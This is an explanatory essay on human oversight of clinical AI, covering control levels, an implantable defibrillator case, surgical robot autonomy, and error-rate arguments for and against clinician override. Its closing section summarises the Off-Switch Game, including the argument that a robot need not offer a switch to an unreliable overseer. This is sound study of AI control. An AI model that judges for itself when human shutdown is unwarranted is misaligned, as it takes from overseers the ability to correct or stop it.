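# Human Intervention in Clinical AI: When It Protects Patients, When It Adds Risk, and How Stop Mechanisms Work

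## Degrees of human control over clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that helps diagnose or treat patients. Some of it only advises, and some acts directly on the body. For example, a radiologist may read scans with a program that marks suspicious areas, and she confirms or rejects each mark before signing the report. An implantable cardioverter defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, with wires (leads) running into the heart, and measures the heart's rhythm. When the rhythm meets criteria that a cardiologist has programmed, the device paces or shocks the heart without waiting for anyone's approval, because a patient in ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping, has only minutes to live.

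Regulators and ethics guidelines usually want a clinician to be able to check, override or stop a clinical AI system. This is easy to arrange for the radiologist's program but close to impossible for the defibrillator when it must act. Other tasks fall between these two, where a person could step in but might do more harm than the machine would. People disagree about which tasks those are and what to do about them.

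### Direct control, supervisory control and no control

Defibrillators mostly follow fixed rules, which some people would not call AI, but the problem of control is the same. COCIR's *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021) sets aside the question of what counts as AI and discusses software in general. COCIR, the European trade association for makers of radiological, electromedical and healthcare IT products, wrote it partly to argue that existing EU law already covered AI in medical devices. Its legal conclusions therefore come from an interested party, but the paper's terms are still useful. It classifies devices by controllability, meaning an outside operator's ability to intervene or deactivate the device in time.

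*Artificial Intelligence* (Cobbaert, 2021), a chapter in RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, defines the types of control. The chapter shares much of its wording with the text from the trade association COCIR. Under direct control, the AI performs a task and then waits for the user to act before it continues, as the radiologist's program does. Under supervisory control, the AI senses, decides and acts on its own while a user watches and can intervene, as when a robot mills bone for a knee implant and the surgeon watches the cutting tool. Under no control, the AI also senses, decides and acts, but the user cannot intervene in time, and COCIR calls such a device autonomous. For example, a cardiologist can reprogram a defibrillator or switch it off, but she cannot review a particular shock in the seconds before the device delivers it.

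Policy documents mostly use other terms. The *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a self-assessment checklist from the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI that the European Commission set up, defines them. Human in the loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, and COCIR equates it with direct control. Human on the loop corresponds to supervisory control, although the expert group's definition is broader and includes intervention during the system's design. The narrower sense, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, is the useful one for a bedside device.

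Human in command means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity and decide whether, when and how to use it. This is a different kind of control from being in or on the loop. For example, a cardiologist is in command of a defibrillator when she decides whether a patient should have one and sets the heart rate at which it will fire, even though she is neither in nor on the loop when it fires.

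Authors use these labels inconsistently. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) describe a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial. They call this human in command, but under the expert group's definition it looks more like human in the loop. Their main proposal is to choose the form of oversight by risk, with a person in the loop when the risk is high or medium and on the loop when it is low. Their low-risk example is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and flags the ones it cannot handle.

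The defibrillator does not fit that scheme. Because a wrong or missed shock can do grave harm, the scheme would put a person in the loop, but a patient in ventricular fibrillation could die while the device waited for an answer. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that human review can delay urgent decisions. It seems better to treat the time available as a criterion separate from risk. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the expert group had already accepted in its 2019 guidelines that intervention in every decision cycle is often not possible or not necessarily desirable.

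### What an intervention needs

To take control of a device or deactivate it, a person needs situational awareness, enough time, and a means of acting, such as a physical control or a communication link. The trade association COCIR lists these conditions in nearly the same words as *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross on human control over weapons. However, the Red Cross report sets the conditions for a human on the loop, while COCIR applies them to a human in the loop. The time condition is much harder to meet for someone on the loop, because the system carries on while the person thinks, whereas a person in the loop has as long as the patient's illness allows.

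Situational awareness is the operator's knowledge of what the device and the patient are doing at the moment of intervention. The ICRC cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example of how switching from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know the current state of the aircraft. The pilots had working controls, but this did not prevent the crash.

The same report uses air defence systems that fire by themselves under human supervision to show that an operator may have too little time to intervene. Some of these systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. The report predicts the same problem in a self-driving car whose driver has to take over and brake to prevent a collision.

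*A Case of 25 Inappropriate Automatic Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Shocks* (Morrison, Voleti and Cannizzaro, 2023) gives a clinical example of the missing mechanism. A man in his seventies was sitting in a chair when his defibrillator began to shock him. He reached the emergency department awake and alert. He received another shock while the cardiac monitor showed a normal rhythm, so the staff assumed the shock was inappropriate. They also had time to intervene, since the shocks kept coming. Doctors can suspend a defibrillator's shocks by laying a magnet on the chest over the device. The first magnet did not stop the shocks, but placing a second on top of it did, possibly because the stronger field closed the magnetic switch inside the device. The device recorded 25 inappropriate shocks that morning, along with 22 bursts of rapid pacing meant to break a dangerous rhythm. The probable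 cause was fractured leads.

In this case too, the staff were only partly aware of what was happening. At one point the monitor showed a normal rhythm while the defibrillator was registering ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. The staff could see the patient's actual rhythm, but they learned what the defibrillator was reading only when they interrogated it.

Early warning of a failing defibrillator lead may reduce the need for magnets. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* is a small retrospective study of patients at a single centre whose defibrillator leads had failed. Of the 35 patients whose device had a lead alert, 3 received inappropriate shocks, compared with 16 of the 59 without one. Patients without an alert also received more shocks each, an average of 11 compared with 1. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the alert may not explain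 the whole difference.

Someone with the awareness, time and mechanism to intervene can still do so badly or fail to do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Cobbaert gives the example of a driver supervising a partly self-driving car who, after perhaps 100,000 km without an accident, no longer pays enough attention to take over. Deskilling is a clinician's loss of ability through reliance on automation.

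### Levels of autonomy in surgical robots

Surgery has a finer scale, with six levels. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Medical robotics*, partly because medical robots lacked the kind of scale that road vehicles already had.

- Level 0, no autonomy. The robot follows the user's commands. A surgical robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements belongs here, because its output is still the motion the surgeon wanted.
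- Level 1, robot assistance. The surgeon has continuous control and the robot adds mechanical guidance, for example through a virtual fixture, a boundary in software that constrains where the instrument can go.
- Level 2, task autonomy. A person starts a specific task and the robot carries it out. The surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, the robot sews it, and the surgeon monitors and intervenes as needed.
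- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The system generates strategies for a task and a person selects or approves one, after which the robot can work without close oversight. One example is a powered leg prosthesis that senses the wearer's desire to move and adjusts without direct attention.
- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor, much as a surgical resident operates under an attending surgeon.
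- Level 5, full autonomy. The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human.

In 2017, Yang and colleagues called the Level 5 robotic surgeon science fiction, and *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) reports that no system has reached that level yet. Yang and colleagues also warned that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills may decline as robots take over more of the work, which is deskilling as defined above.

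Most surgical robots in ordinary use are near the bottom of the scale. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for 2015 to 2023. It rated 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Its scale starts at Level 1, so it has no separate level for robots that the surgeon controls entirely, such as the da Vinci, which Yang's definitions would put at Level 0. The AquaBeam, rated Level 2, removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete. The TSolution One, rated Level 3, uses software to design a hip or knee procedure around the patient's anatomy, and its robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it holds that the surgeon has direct and continuous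 control of every robot it has cleared, but this is hard to reconcile with the TSolution One, which mills bone on its own.

Raters disagree on the levels, even for robots that all cut bone to a plan made in advance while a clinician supervises. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) puts dental robots that drill the jaw at Level 2, Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at Level 3, and *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic bone milling at Level 4.

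Much of the disagreement probably comes from rating different functions of the robot. The TSolution One's planning software generates a strategy for a person to approve, which is Level 3 under Yang's definitions. The milling alone fits Level 2, because it is a task that the surgeon starts and watches. Level 4 would require the robot to make medical decisions, and it is difficult to see what medical decision is left for the robot after the surgeon has validated the plan.

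It is therefore safer to assign a level to each function than to the whole device. COCIR calls a product a hybrid device if people have direct or supervisory control over some of its functions and no control over others. *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends declaring, for each automated function, who may override it, how it hands over to a person, and who is accountable for supervising it. Lee and colleagues point out that how dangerous a function is depends on the procedure, so the level alone is not enough to judge the danger.

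### Declining, overriding, pausing and stopping

"Intervention" covers several acts that need different controls and carry different risks. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, lists several of them separately.

Declining to use a system happens before it does anything in the case. For example, a radiologist might read a scan without the program because she knows it performs poorly on patients with metal implants. This requires the authority to decide, but no special control on the device.

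An override replaces or reverses one particular output while the system keeps running. The radiologist rejects a mark on one scan, for example, and uses the same program on the next. An override works only before the output takes effect or while someone can still undo it, so it cannot help once a device has delivered a shock.

Pausing suspends the system's operation with the intention of resuming it. The magnet on the defibrillator patient's chest did this. Stopping ends the operation until someone starts the system again, as when the cardiology team turned the device off. A stop mechanism is any control that pauses or stops the system. A person can trigger it, or the machine can trigger it itself, for instance when it detects a malfunction.

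Pausing or stopping a system also removes its benefits. Before the magnets were applied, the patient in Morrison and colleagues' report spent about two minutes in ventricular tachycardia, until a shock from his defibrillator restored a normal rhythm. The device's own faulty pacing had caused the tachycardia, but a defibrillator with suspended therapies would not have treated tachycardia from any cause. Designers therefore distinguish switching a device off from bringing it to a safe state, in which the risk to the patient after the halt is acceptable.

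### Where the positions part

There are broadly three positions on human control over clinical AI. The first is to keep a clinician able to intervene in every system. The second is to remove human intervention where it adds risk, which COCIR thinks may be necessary for a robot that operates on the eye. The third is selective deferral, a rule by which the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician.

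The main questions on which they disagree are:

- Whether people improve the decisions. A clinician who reviews an AI system's output may correct its errors, but she may also overrule it when it was right.
- Whether people can act in time, given what they know at that moment and how fast the procedure moves.
- Whether stopping is safe, since a halt can leave a patient in the middle of an operation or without treatment.
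- What the law demands when a duty to allow human oversight collides with a duty to reduce risks as far as possible.
- Who answers for harm if no clinician looked at the case, or if one did look but had no realistic chance to change the outcome.

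## The case for keeping a clinician able to intervene

Doctors' organisations make this case most firmly. In a position paper, the German Medical Association (2026) argues that physicians are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment, so they must be able to oversee all of it, including the recommendations of machine learning systems. "This task cannot be delegated, especially not to AI," the association writes. It wants whoever oversees a high-risk system to be able to decline to use it, override its output or halt it safely.

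The association was responding to a European Commission proposal to exempt AI medical devices from most of the EU's AI Act, and other groups responded with similar demands. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, asks in *Proposed amendments to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that medical devices stay subject to human oversight and continuous monitoring. It also wants the Act to cover agentic AI, meaning systems that act by themselves. Five organisations representing consumers, hospitals, pharmacists and digital-rights campaigners signed CPME's open letter *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), which asks for human oversight "with safeguards against automation bias". EMSA, the European medical students' association, appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that one should guard against a serious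 harm without waiting for proof that it will happen.

Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that no AI diagnostic system should be deployed in sub-Saharan Africa, however accurate it is, unless a patient or clinician can require human review before its output takes clinical effect. A system could meet this condition while deciding most cases alone, as long as someone could request a review in time. The German association goes further and wants physicians to oversee every part of the process.

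The European statements are campaign documents, and none contains data showing that patients do better when a clinician can intervene. The case therefore depends on how good the arguments are.

### A second check with different errors

Suppose a program misses 5 in every 100 brain haemorrhages on CT scans and a radiologist misses 10 in every 100. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same haemorrhage in only about 1 case in 200. For this to work, the radiologist has to read the whole scan, and clinicians have to follow up a finding by either one. If she looks only at the places the program has marked, she will miss everything the program missed.

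Clinicians and software are likely to make different errors. Fatigue and interruptions can affect a radiologist but not software, which has other weaknesses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists several: software's performance can degrade over time (model drift), it can fail in situations its developers did not expect, and attackers can manipulate it in ways that are hard to detect. Testing before sale will not reveal a change that happens two years later. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a paper by three academics, likewise argues that many risks arise only once health professionals use a device.

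For the defibrillator patient, the hospital's cardiac monitor was an independent check of this kind, because it did not depend on his fractured leads.

Some evidence for human review also comes from outside medicine. Michigan used software called MIDAS to find fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93% of the software's fraud findings were wrong when no person was involved, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and a reviewer who still gets 44% of fraud findings wrong is a poor safeguard. It is also easier to improve on a system that is nearly always wrong than on one that is nearly always right, and hospitals would presumably buy only systems that are nearly always right.

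### Facts missing from the input

An output that is correct for most patients can be wrong for a particular one. Crootof and colleagues, American law professors, give the example of software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails if the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or if the hospital has no blood to give. A physician who knows this can adjust the estimate or choose another treatment.

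This argument seems stronger than the one about independent errors, because the physician only needs to know something relevant that the software lacks. She doesn't have to be better at the software's own task. However, she loses this advantage if developers can add the missing fact to the input, as they sometimes can. Crootof and colleagues also warn that tailoring is easy to take too far. Every patient is unusual in some way, and a clinician who treats each difference as a reason to depart from the recommendation will lose the software's consistency and accuracy.

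### Harms that nobody can undo

Brown and Yamoah discuss software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. If it wrongly clears someone with active disease, that person goes untreated and can infect others. A clinician who reviews the result before the patient goes home has a chance to prevent this, but an audit a month later can only prevent future cases.

The slowness of human review can be an advantage. Crootof and colleagues point out that many harms come from the speed of automated decisions, and that requiring a person to approve each one slows them down.

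This reasoning assumes that acting wrongly is worse than waiting. That is plausible when a surgeon is about to remove an organ based on an AI reading, but false when a defibrillator has detected ventricular fibrillation, because waiting can kill the patient, which is as irreversible as any harm from the shock. The precautionary principle has the same weakness, because it gives no clear answer when either the machine's error or the delay could be fatal.

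### The patient's claim to human review

CAD4TB, the tuberculosis software that Brown and Yamoah describe, did reasonably well in an early validation in Tanzania. Its area under the curve was 0.84, so it would score a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis above a randomly chosen control about 84% of the time. Screening programmes can run it in remote places with no internet and no trained reader, which is its main attraction where radiologists are scarce. But according to Brown and Yamoah, nobody tells patients that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and patients have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and health platforms run chatbots that assess symptoms, and some people decide whether to see a doctor mainly on the chatbot's advice.

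Brown and Yamoah derive a right to human review from informed consent. They consider it a medical act when software analyses a patient's data and produces a clinical result, so the patient is entitled to know about it, refuse it or ask for a person to review the result.

Other people want a human involved to protect the patient's dignity. Crootof and colleagues describe a strong version of this argument, in which letting a machine make an important decision reduces a person to data, even when the decision is right. In the weaker version, the human matters because she can listen to the patient's circumstances and give him a way to contest the result. No trial could refute the strong version, because it does not depend on accuracy. But the right it supports belongs to the patient, who might prefer the machine if it makes fewer mistakes.

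This right seems most needed where health services use the software because they lack specialists, but it is unclear how it would work there. A patient who asks for a specialist's review may have to wait a long time or travel far. Brown and Yamoah leave the feasibility of override in such places to future research, and they call their principles hypotheses rather than evidence-based conclusions.

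### Nine jobs for a human

Correcting errors, supplying context and respecting a patient's dignity are different jobs, and a clinician may do one well and another badly. Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons why lawmakers might put a person in the loop:

- **Corrective.** The person fixes wrong outputs, adapts correct ones to the circumstances, or counteracts bias.
- **Resilience.** The person takes over or stops the system when it breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails.
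- **Justificatory.** The person gives reasons for a decision, which the software may be unable to supply.
- **Dignitary.** The person's involvement shows respect for whoever the decision affects.
- **Accountability.** Someone answers for the outcome.
- **Stand-in.** The person's presence proves that somebody has done something about the risks, whether or not it helps.
- **Friction.** The person slows the system down.
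- **Warm body.** The person keeps her job.
- **Interface.** The person helps others to use the system, for example by turning a patient's vague description of symptoms into medical terms that the software accepts.

These jobs need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs insight into how the system reached it but does not have to be able to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame (a "liability sponge," a term Crootof and colleagues borrow from Elish and Hwang) needs no power at all. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to say which job they have in mind, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person is doing it.

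The German association argues that physicians must have power over the decision because they are accountable for it. This is a good reason not to hold physicians liable for decisions they cannot control, but it does not show that their power makes patients safer. Removing both their responsibility and their power would also solve the liability problem.

Doctors' organisations also have an interest in the "warm-body" job of preserving human employment. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that AI assists doctors rather than replacing them. They warn that professionals often defend their jobs by claiming to correct errors. The consumer groups that signed the open letter have no medical jobs to protect, so this suspicion doesn't apply to them. The three law professors disagree about whether clinicians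 do correct errors, and Price, one of the three, has argued elsewhere that physicians often won't make medical AI better.

### Green's objection

The main criticism of human oversight comes from Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee algorithms in courts, policing, welfare and other public services. He concluded that, according to most of the evidence, people generally cannot provide this oversight, although the policies centrally assume they can.

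People overseeing algorithms can defer to them too much or override them too often. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate, although they did not have to follow it. Judges in several parts of the United States have often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial. Green argues that these overrides mostly made matters worse, partly because the judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

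The usual remedies for automation bias do not work well. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong.

Green thinks there is a structural reason for this. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check the algorithm's predictions. Judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one, so the staff have a harder task than before.

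Green also argues that oversight requirements legitimise bad systems. A promise that a human will check everything reassures the public, so an agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch it. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks policymakers should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it only on condition that people override it often.

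His evidence is mostly about government, and medicine differs in ways that may help the clinician. A judge who doubts a risk score cannot find out what the defendant would do if released, but a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can often examine the patient again or order another test. This helps only if the doctor doubts the diagnosis, and automation bias makes that less likely.

### What would make oversight work

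Defenders of oversight reply that Green has shown how badly people oversee algorithms under poor conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed but point to cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can really change the outcome. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
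- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Fatigue can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

The first two roughly match the mechanism and situational awareness an operator needs to take control of a device. The other two concern the operator's state of mind, which an employer can influence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats these two partly as a matter of work design, since the job has to keep people willing and attentive.

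To be able to intervene, hospital clinicians need time, training, authority and a good interface. Gaube and colleagues outline an arrangement for software that checks head CT scans for haemorrhages. Radiologists or emergency doctors review what it flags, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a safety officer watches for model drift. The hospital sets aside time for the reviews and gives the front-line radiologists a way to reach the senior one. CPME demands that providers and hospitals be obliged to train their staff in AI.

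The authority to intervene is of little use without a good interface. In 2017 the captain of the USS John McCain, an American destroyer, made his ship more dangerous by putting an error-prone navigation system into manual mode. According to Crootof and colleagues, he did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed his helmsmen to transfer steering control without realising it. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died.

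Some design changes seem to help. Green mentions asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which keeps the second opinion more independent. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the person chooses from a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. This made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks, but it did so by limiting what the person could choose.

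For the reply to succeed, it has to show more than that clinicians catch some errors. They must catch more than they introduce. Suppose that a system is wrong in 5% of cases and a clinician corrects half of its errors. In 1,000 cases she fixes 25. The system was right in the other 950, and if she wrongly overrides more than about 2.6% of those, she does more harm than good. In general, her interventions reduce the number of errors only if

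*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly changes. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases and she still corrects half of its errors, the most she can afford to spoil falls to about 0.5%. So the better the system, the harder it is for a clinician to improve on it. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, and where a missed haemorrhage is much worse than a false alarm, it may be worth accepting more wrong overrides in order to catch it.

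Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. At the most demanding level, which they call synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

This brings them fairly close to Green, who does not want to abolish human oversight. He would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is fit for the decision and that people can oversee it as proposed. The agency would then have to submit this evidence for public approval. The German association says human oversight "must always be ensured" and sets no such condition. Green, however, would let a trustworthy algorithm make most or all of the decisions where little human discretion is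 needed, because too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

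## The case for removing human intervention

The trade association COCIR goes further than Green, arguing that EU law may sometimes require medical device manufacturers to remove clinician intervention. The law obliges them to reduce risks as far as possible, including the risk that people use a device incorrectly. If a clinician's intervention is itself one of those risks, a manufacturer that keeps it has arguably not met this obligation.

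### Too little knowledge or too little time

An operator who takes over from a machine may not know what state it is in, as happened to the pilots of Air France Flight 447. Even an operator who knows exactly what is wrong may be too slow or imprecise to fix it. Cobbaert points out that a computer can deal with a situation before a signal has passed from a person's eye to the brain and on to the hands. He concludes that a device that relies mainly on human attention cannot keep up with the speed and volume of automated decisions.

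Cobbaert and COCIR both give the example of an AI robot that operates on the eye. They provide no measurements, but a rough calculation illustrates their concern. People take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. If an instrument slips forward at 1 mm per second, it travels a quarter of a millimetre in that time, roughly the thickness of the retina, so the injury would happen before the surgeon could react.

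Cobbaert proposes replacing real-time control with continuous oversight and periodic reviews of the robot's performance, for individual patients or groups. Such reviews can protect only later patients, and only if someone collects the outcomes and acts on them.

The eye-surgery argument is a stronger case for removing the surgeon's control over steering the robot than for removing her ability to stop it. Even if she cannot accurately correct a movement of a tenth of a millimetre, she may still notice that the patient is waking up or that the robot is about to operate on the wrong eye. A manufacturer could remove the steering and keep a stop button, provided that the robot can halt safely with an instrument inside the eye.

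COCIR accepts that a clinician's awareness and judgement can make a device safer, and warns that automation can cause deskilling or require users to have more training than before.

Other industry groups made similar points while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. MedTech Europe, the trade association for the medical technology industry, warns in *Key messages on the proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules* that human oversight "must not become undue human interference". It argues that too much oversight or intervention could worsen a device's balance of benefit and risk and cause some devices to malfunction, but it doesn't name any such device.

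The *Stakeholder joint statement on access to innovative healthcare* (2023) repeats the warning about benefit and risk on behalf of a wider group, which it says includes manufacturers, health professionals and patient groups. The signatories attribute this warning to the EU's medical device regulations without citing a provision. They object to absolute requirements such as a stop button, but want overseers to have enough training, support and authority for the role.

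COCIR and MedTech Europe represent companies that would have to pay for oversight features and prove that they work. Doctors' organisations have an opposing interest, so neither group's interest shows which side is right. Neither the industry documents nor the doctors' documents include data on whether patients do better with or without human intervention.

### The PCR example

One example in Cobbaert seems to rest on such a comparison. A quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR) test repeatedly copies a piece of genetic material and measures a fluorescent signal that grows with the number of copies. The sooner the signal crosses a threshold, the more of the material the sample contained. Someone has to interpret the resulting curves, and two biologists may read a faint or oddly shaped curve differently.

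According to Cobbaert's chapter for RAPS, the FDA requires manufacturers to deactivate the biologist's ability to intervene in one application that reads these curves, because the AI alone is more precise and reliable than the AI and the biologist together. Removing the biologist gets rid of differences between readers. It also makes it harder for a laboratory to run fewer control samples than the test's manufacturer prescribes. (Control samples have known contents, so they show whether the test is working.)

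If this is right, a regulator has accepted that a trained specialist makes a diagnostic AI worse, but the evidence is thin. The RAPS chapter supports the claim with a footnote to a personal communication from Cobbaert himself, dated 17 February 2020, which names neither the product nor a study. The main text refers to "manufacturers", as though this were a general rule, while the footnote refers only to "the manufacturer". COCIR's paper relies on the same communication, so it is not a second source. No public FDA document appears to state the requirement.

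The nearest thing to a case for removing human intervention is probably the FDA's *CLIA Waiver by Application Approval Determination Decision Summary* for a PCR test that detects Covid-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus. CLIA is the American law on laboratory testing, and a waiver lets people without laboratory training run a test. To qualify as simple enough, a test must need "no operator intervention during the analysis steps". This rule is sensible for untrained operators, but it isn't evidence about whether a molecular biologist would improve the results.

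At least one PCR reader on the European market does the opposite of what Cobbaert describes. Thermo Fisher's *Introducing UgenTec's FastFinder Assay Plugins* describes software that reads the curves with a machine-learning model and flags suspicious samples, such as a weak positive next to a strong one. A trained professional must then confirm or reject the result before anyone can release it. This is a seller's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the professional is right. It doesn't directly contradict Cobbaert, since the products and regulators differ and he thinks the right balance varies from case to case. For instance, he suggests that AI trained on the small datasets available for rare diseases may need a human in the loop.

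### When an override helps

Whether the AI alone is better than the AI plus a biologist depends on the three quantities in the earlier formula: the AI's error rate *e*, the share *c* of its errors that she corrects, and the share of its correct outputs that she spoils, here called *r*. Adding the errors she leaves to the ones she introduces gives a total error rate of

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

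This is lower than *e* only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*r*, which is the earlier condition.

Suppose she corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 1% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | Errors she leaves | Errors she adds | Error rate with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00% | 0.90% | 5.90% |
| 4% | 2.00% | 0.96% | 2.96% |
| 2% | 1.00% | 0.98% | 1.98% |
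| 1% | 0.50% | 0.99% | 1.49% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.00% | 1.05% |

If a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors but spoils 1% of its correct outputs, she lowers the error rate when the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, makes almost no difference at 2%, and raises the error rate at 1%. The break-even point is *e* = *r*/(*c* + *r*), where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of errors she corrects, and *r* is the share of correct outputs she spoils. With these numbers, it is 1.96%. However good the AI becomes, the error rate with her overrides never falls below about 1%, because she still spoils 1% of the correct outputs.

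The clinician's skill is the same in every row. A clinician who improved results with the first version of a hospital's software may worsen them with the third, even if she works the same way. Her skill might even decline, because she gets little practice at recognising errors if they occur only once in a thousand cases.

By the same formula, Cobbaert's PCR claim could be true even if the biologist rarely changed a correct reading. If the AI misread 0.5% of samples and she corrected half of those errors, she would still make the results worse overall if she wrongly changed more than about 1 in 400 of the correct readings.

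A clinician who fails the test need not be removed from the process. COCIR mentions a radiology study in which readers may have become more accurate when the detection software offered more than one option. A hospital could also let the clinician change an output only after a second reader agrees, which would probably lower *r* but might also lower *c*. The values of *c* and *r* in clinical practice have to be determined empirically.

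### Errors of unequal weight

To allow for a missed brain haemorrhage being much worse than an unnecessary second scan, let *H* be the average harm of the errors the clinician corrects and *h* the average harm of those she introduces. Her overrides then reduce total harm if

*ecH* > (1 − *e*)*rh*

At an error rate of 1%, with *c* and *r* as before, she corrects 50 errors in 10,000 cases and introduces 99. So she does more good than harm if the errors she corrects are, on average, about twice as serious as the ones she makes.

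A few grave errors can easily produce that ratio. Suppose that 5 of the AI's 100 errors are grave, each as bad as 100 minor ones, and the other 95 are minor. The AI alone then causes 595 units of harm. The clinician corrects 4 of the grave errors and 46 of the minor ones, which removes 446 units. If the 99 errors she introduces are all minor, the total harm falls to 248 units, less than half of what the AI alone would cause, even though the number of errors rises from 100 to 149.

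However, if 4 of the 99 errors she introduces are grave, because she dismisses 4 real haemorrhages that the AI had found, she adds 495 units and the total rises to 644. Anyone arguing from severity therefore needs evidence about the clinician's worst mistakes as well as the AI's. A clinician who can only add a second scan is much less dangerous than one who can also cancel an alarm.

### The off-switch game

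AI safety researchers have studied a general version of this problem, in which a machine must either act at once or give a person the chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act immediately, which has some value *U* for the human, positive or negative, or it can switch itself off, which has value 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it (value *U*) or switch the robot off (value 0).

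If the human always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting without it, because she allows the action when it would help her and stops it when it would hurt her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to each possibility, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

An off switch is harder to justify when the person who can press it is likely to use it badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They argue that showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is very unlikely to press the switch for a good reason.

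Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being good, worth 10, and a 10% chance of being harmful, worth −30. Acting at once is worth 9 − 3 = 6 on average, while waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9. Waiting for a clinician who stops half of the harmful actions and 1% of the good ones is worth about 7.4, which is still better than acting at once. Waiting for a toddler who presses the switch at random half the time is worth only 3, because he stops half of the good actions as well as half of the harmful ones. The clinician and the toddler have the same *c*, so the difference in *r* decides whether the robot should wait.

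In general, if a harmful action loses *L*, a good one gains *G*, and acting at once is worthwhile on average, then waiting adds

*ecL* − (1 − *e*)*rG*

where *e* is now the chance that the action is harmful. This has the same form as the condition for a useful override, with the loss prevented on one side and the benefit forgone on the other. If *L* and *G* are equal, the two conditions are identical.

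Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with a continuous version. The robot's estimate of *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the human is "noisily rational": the better the action, the likelier she is to allow it. Waiting is best when

*σ*²*k* > |*μ*|*P*

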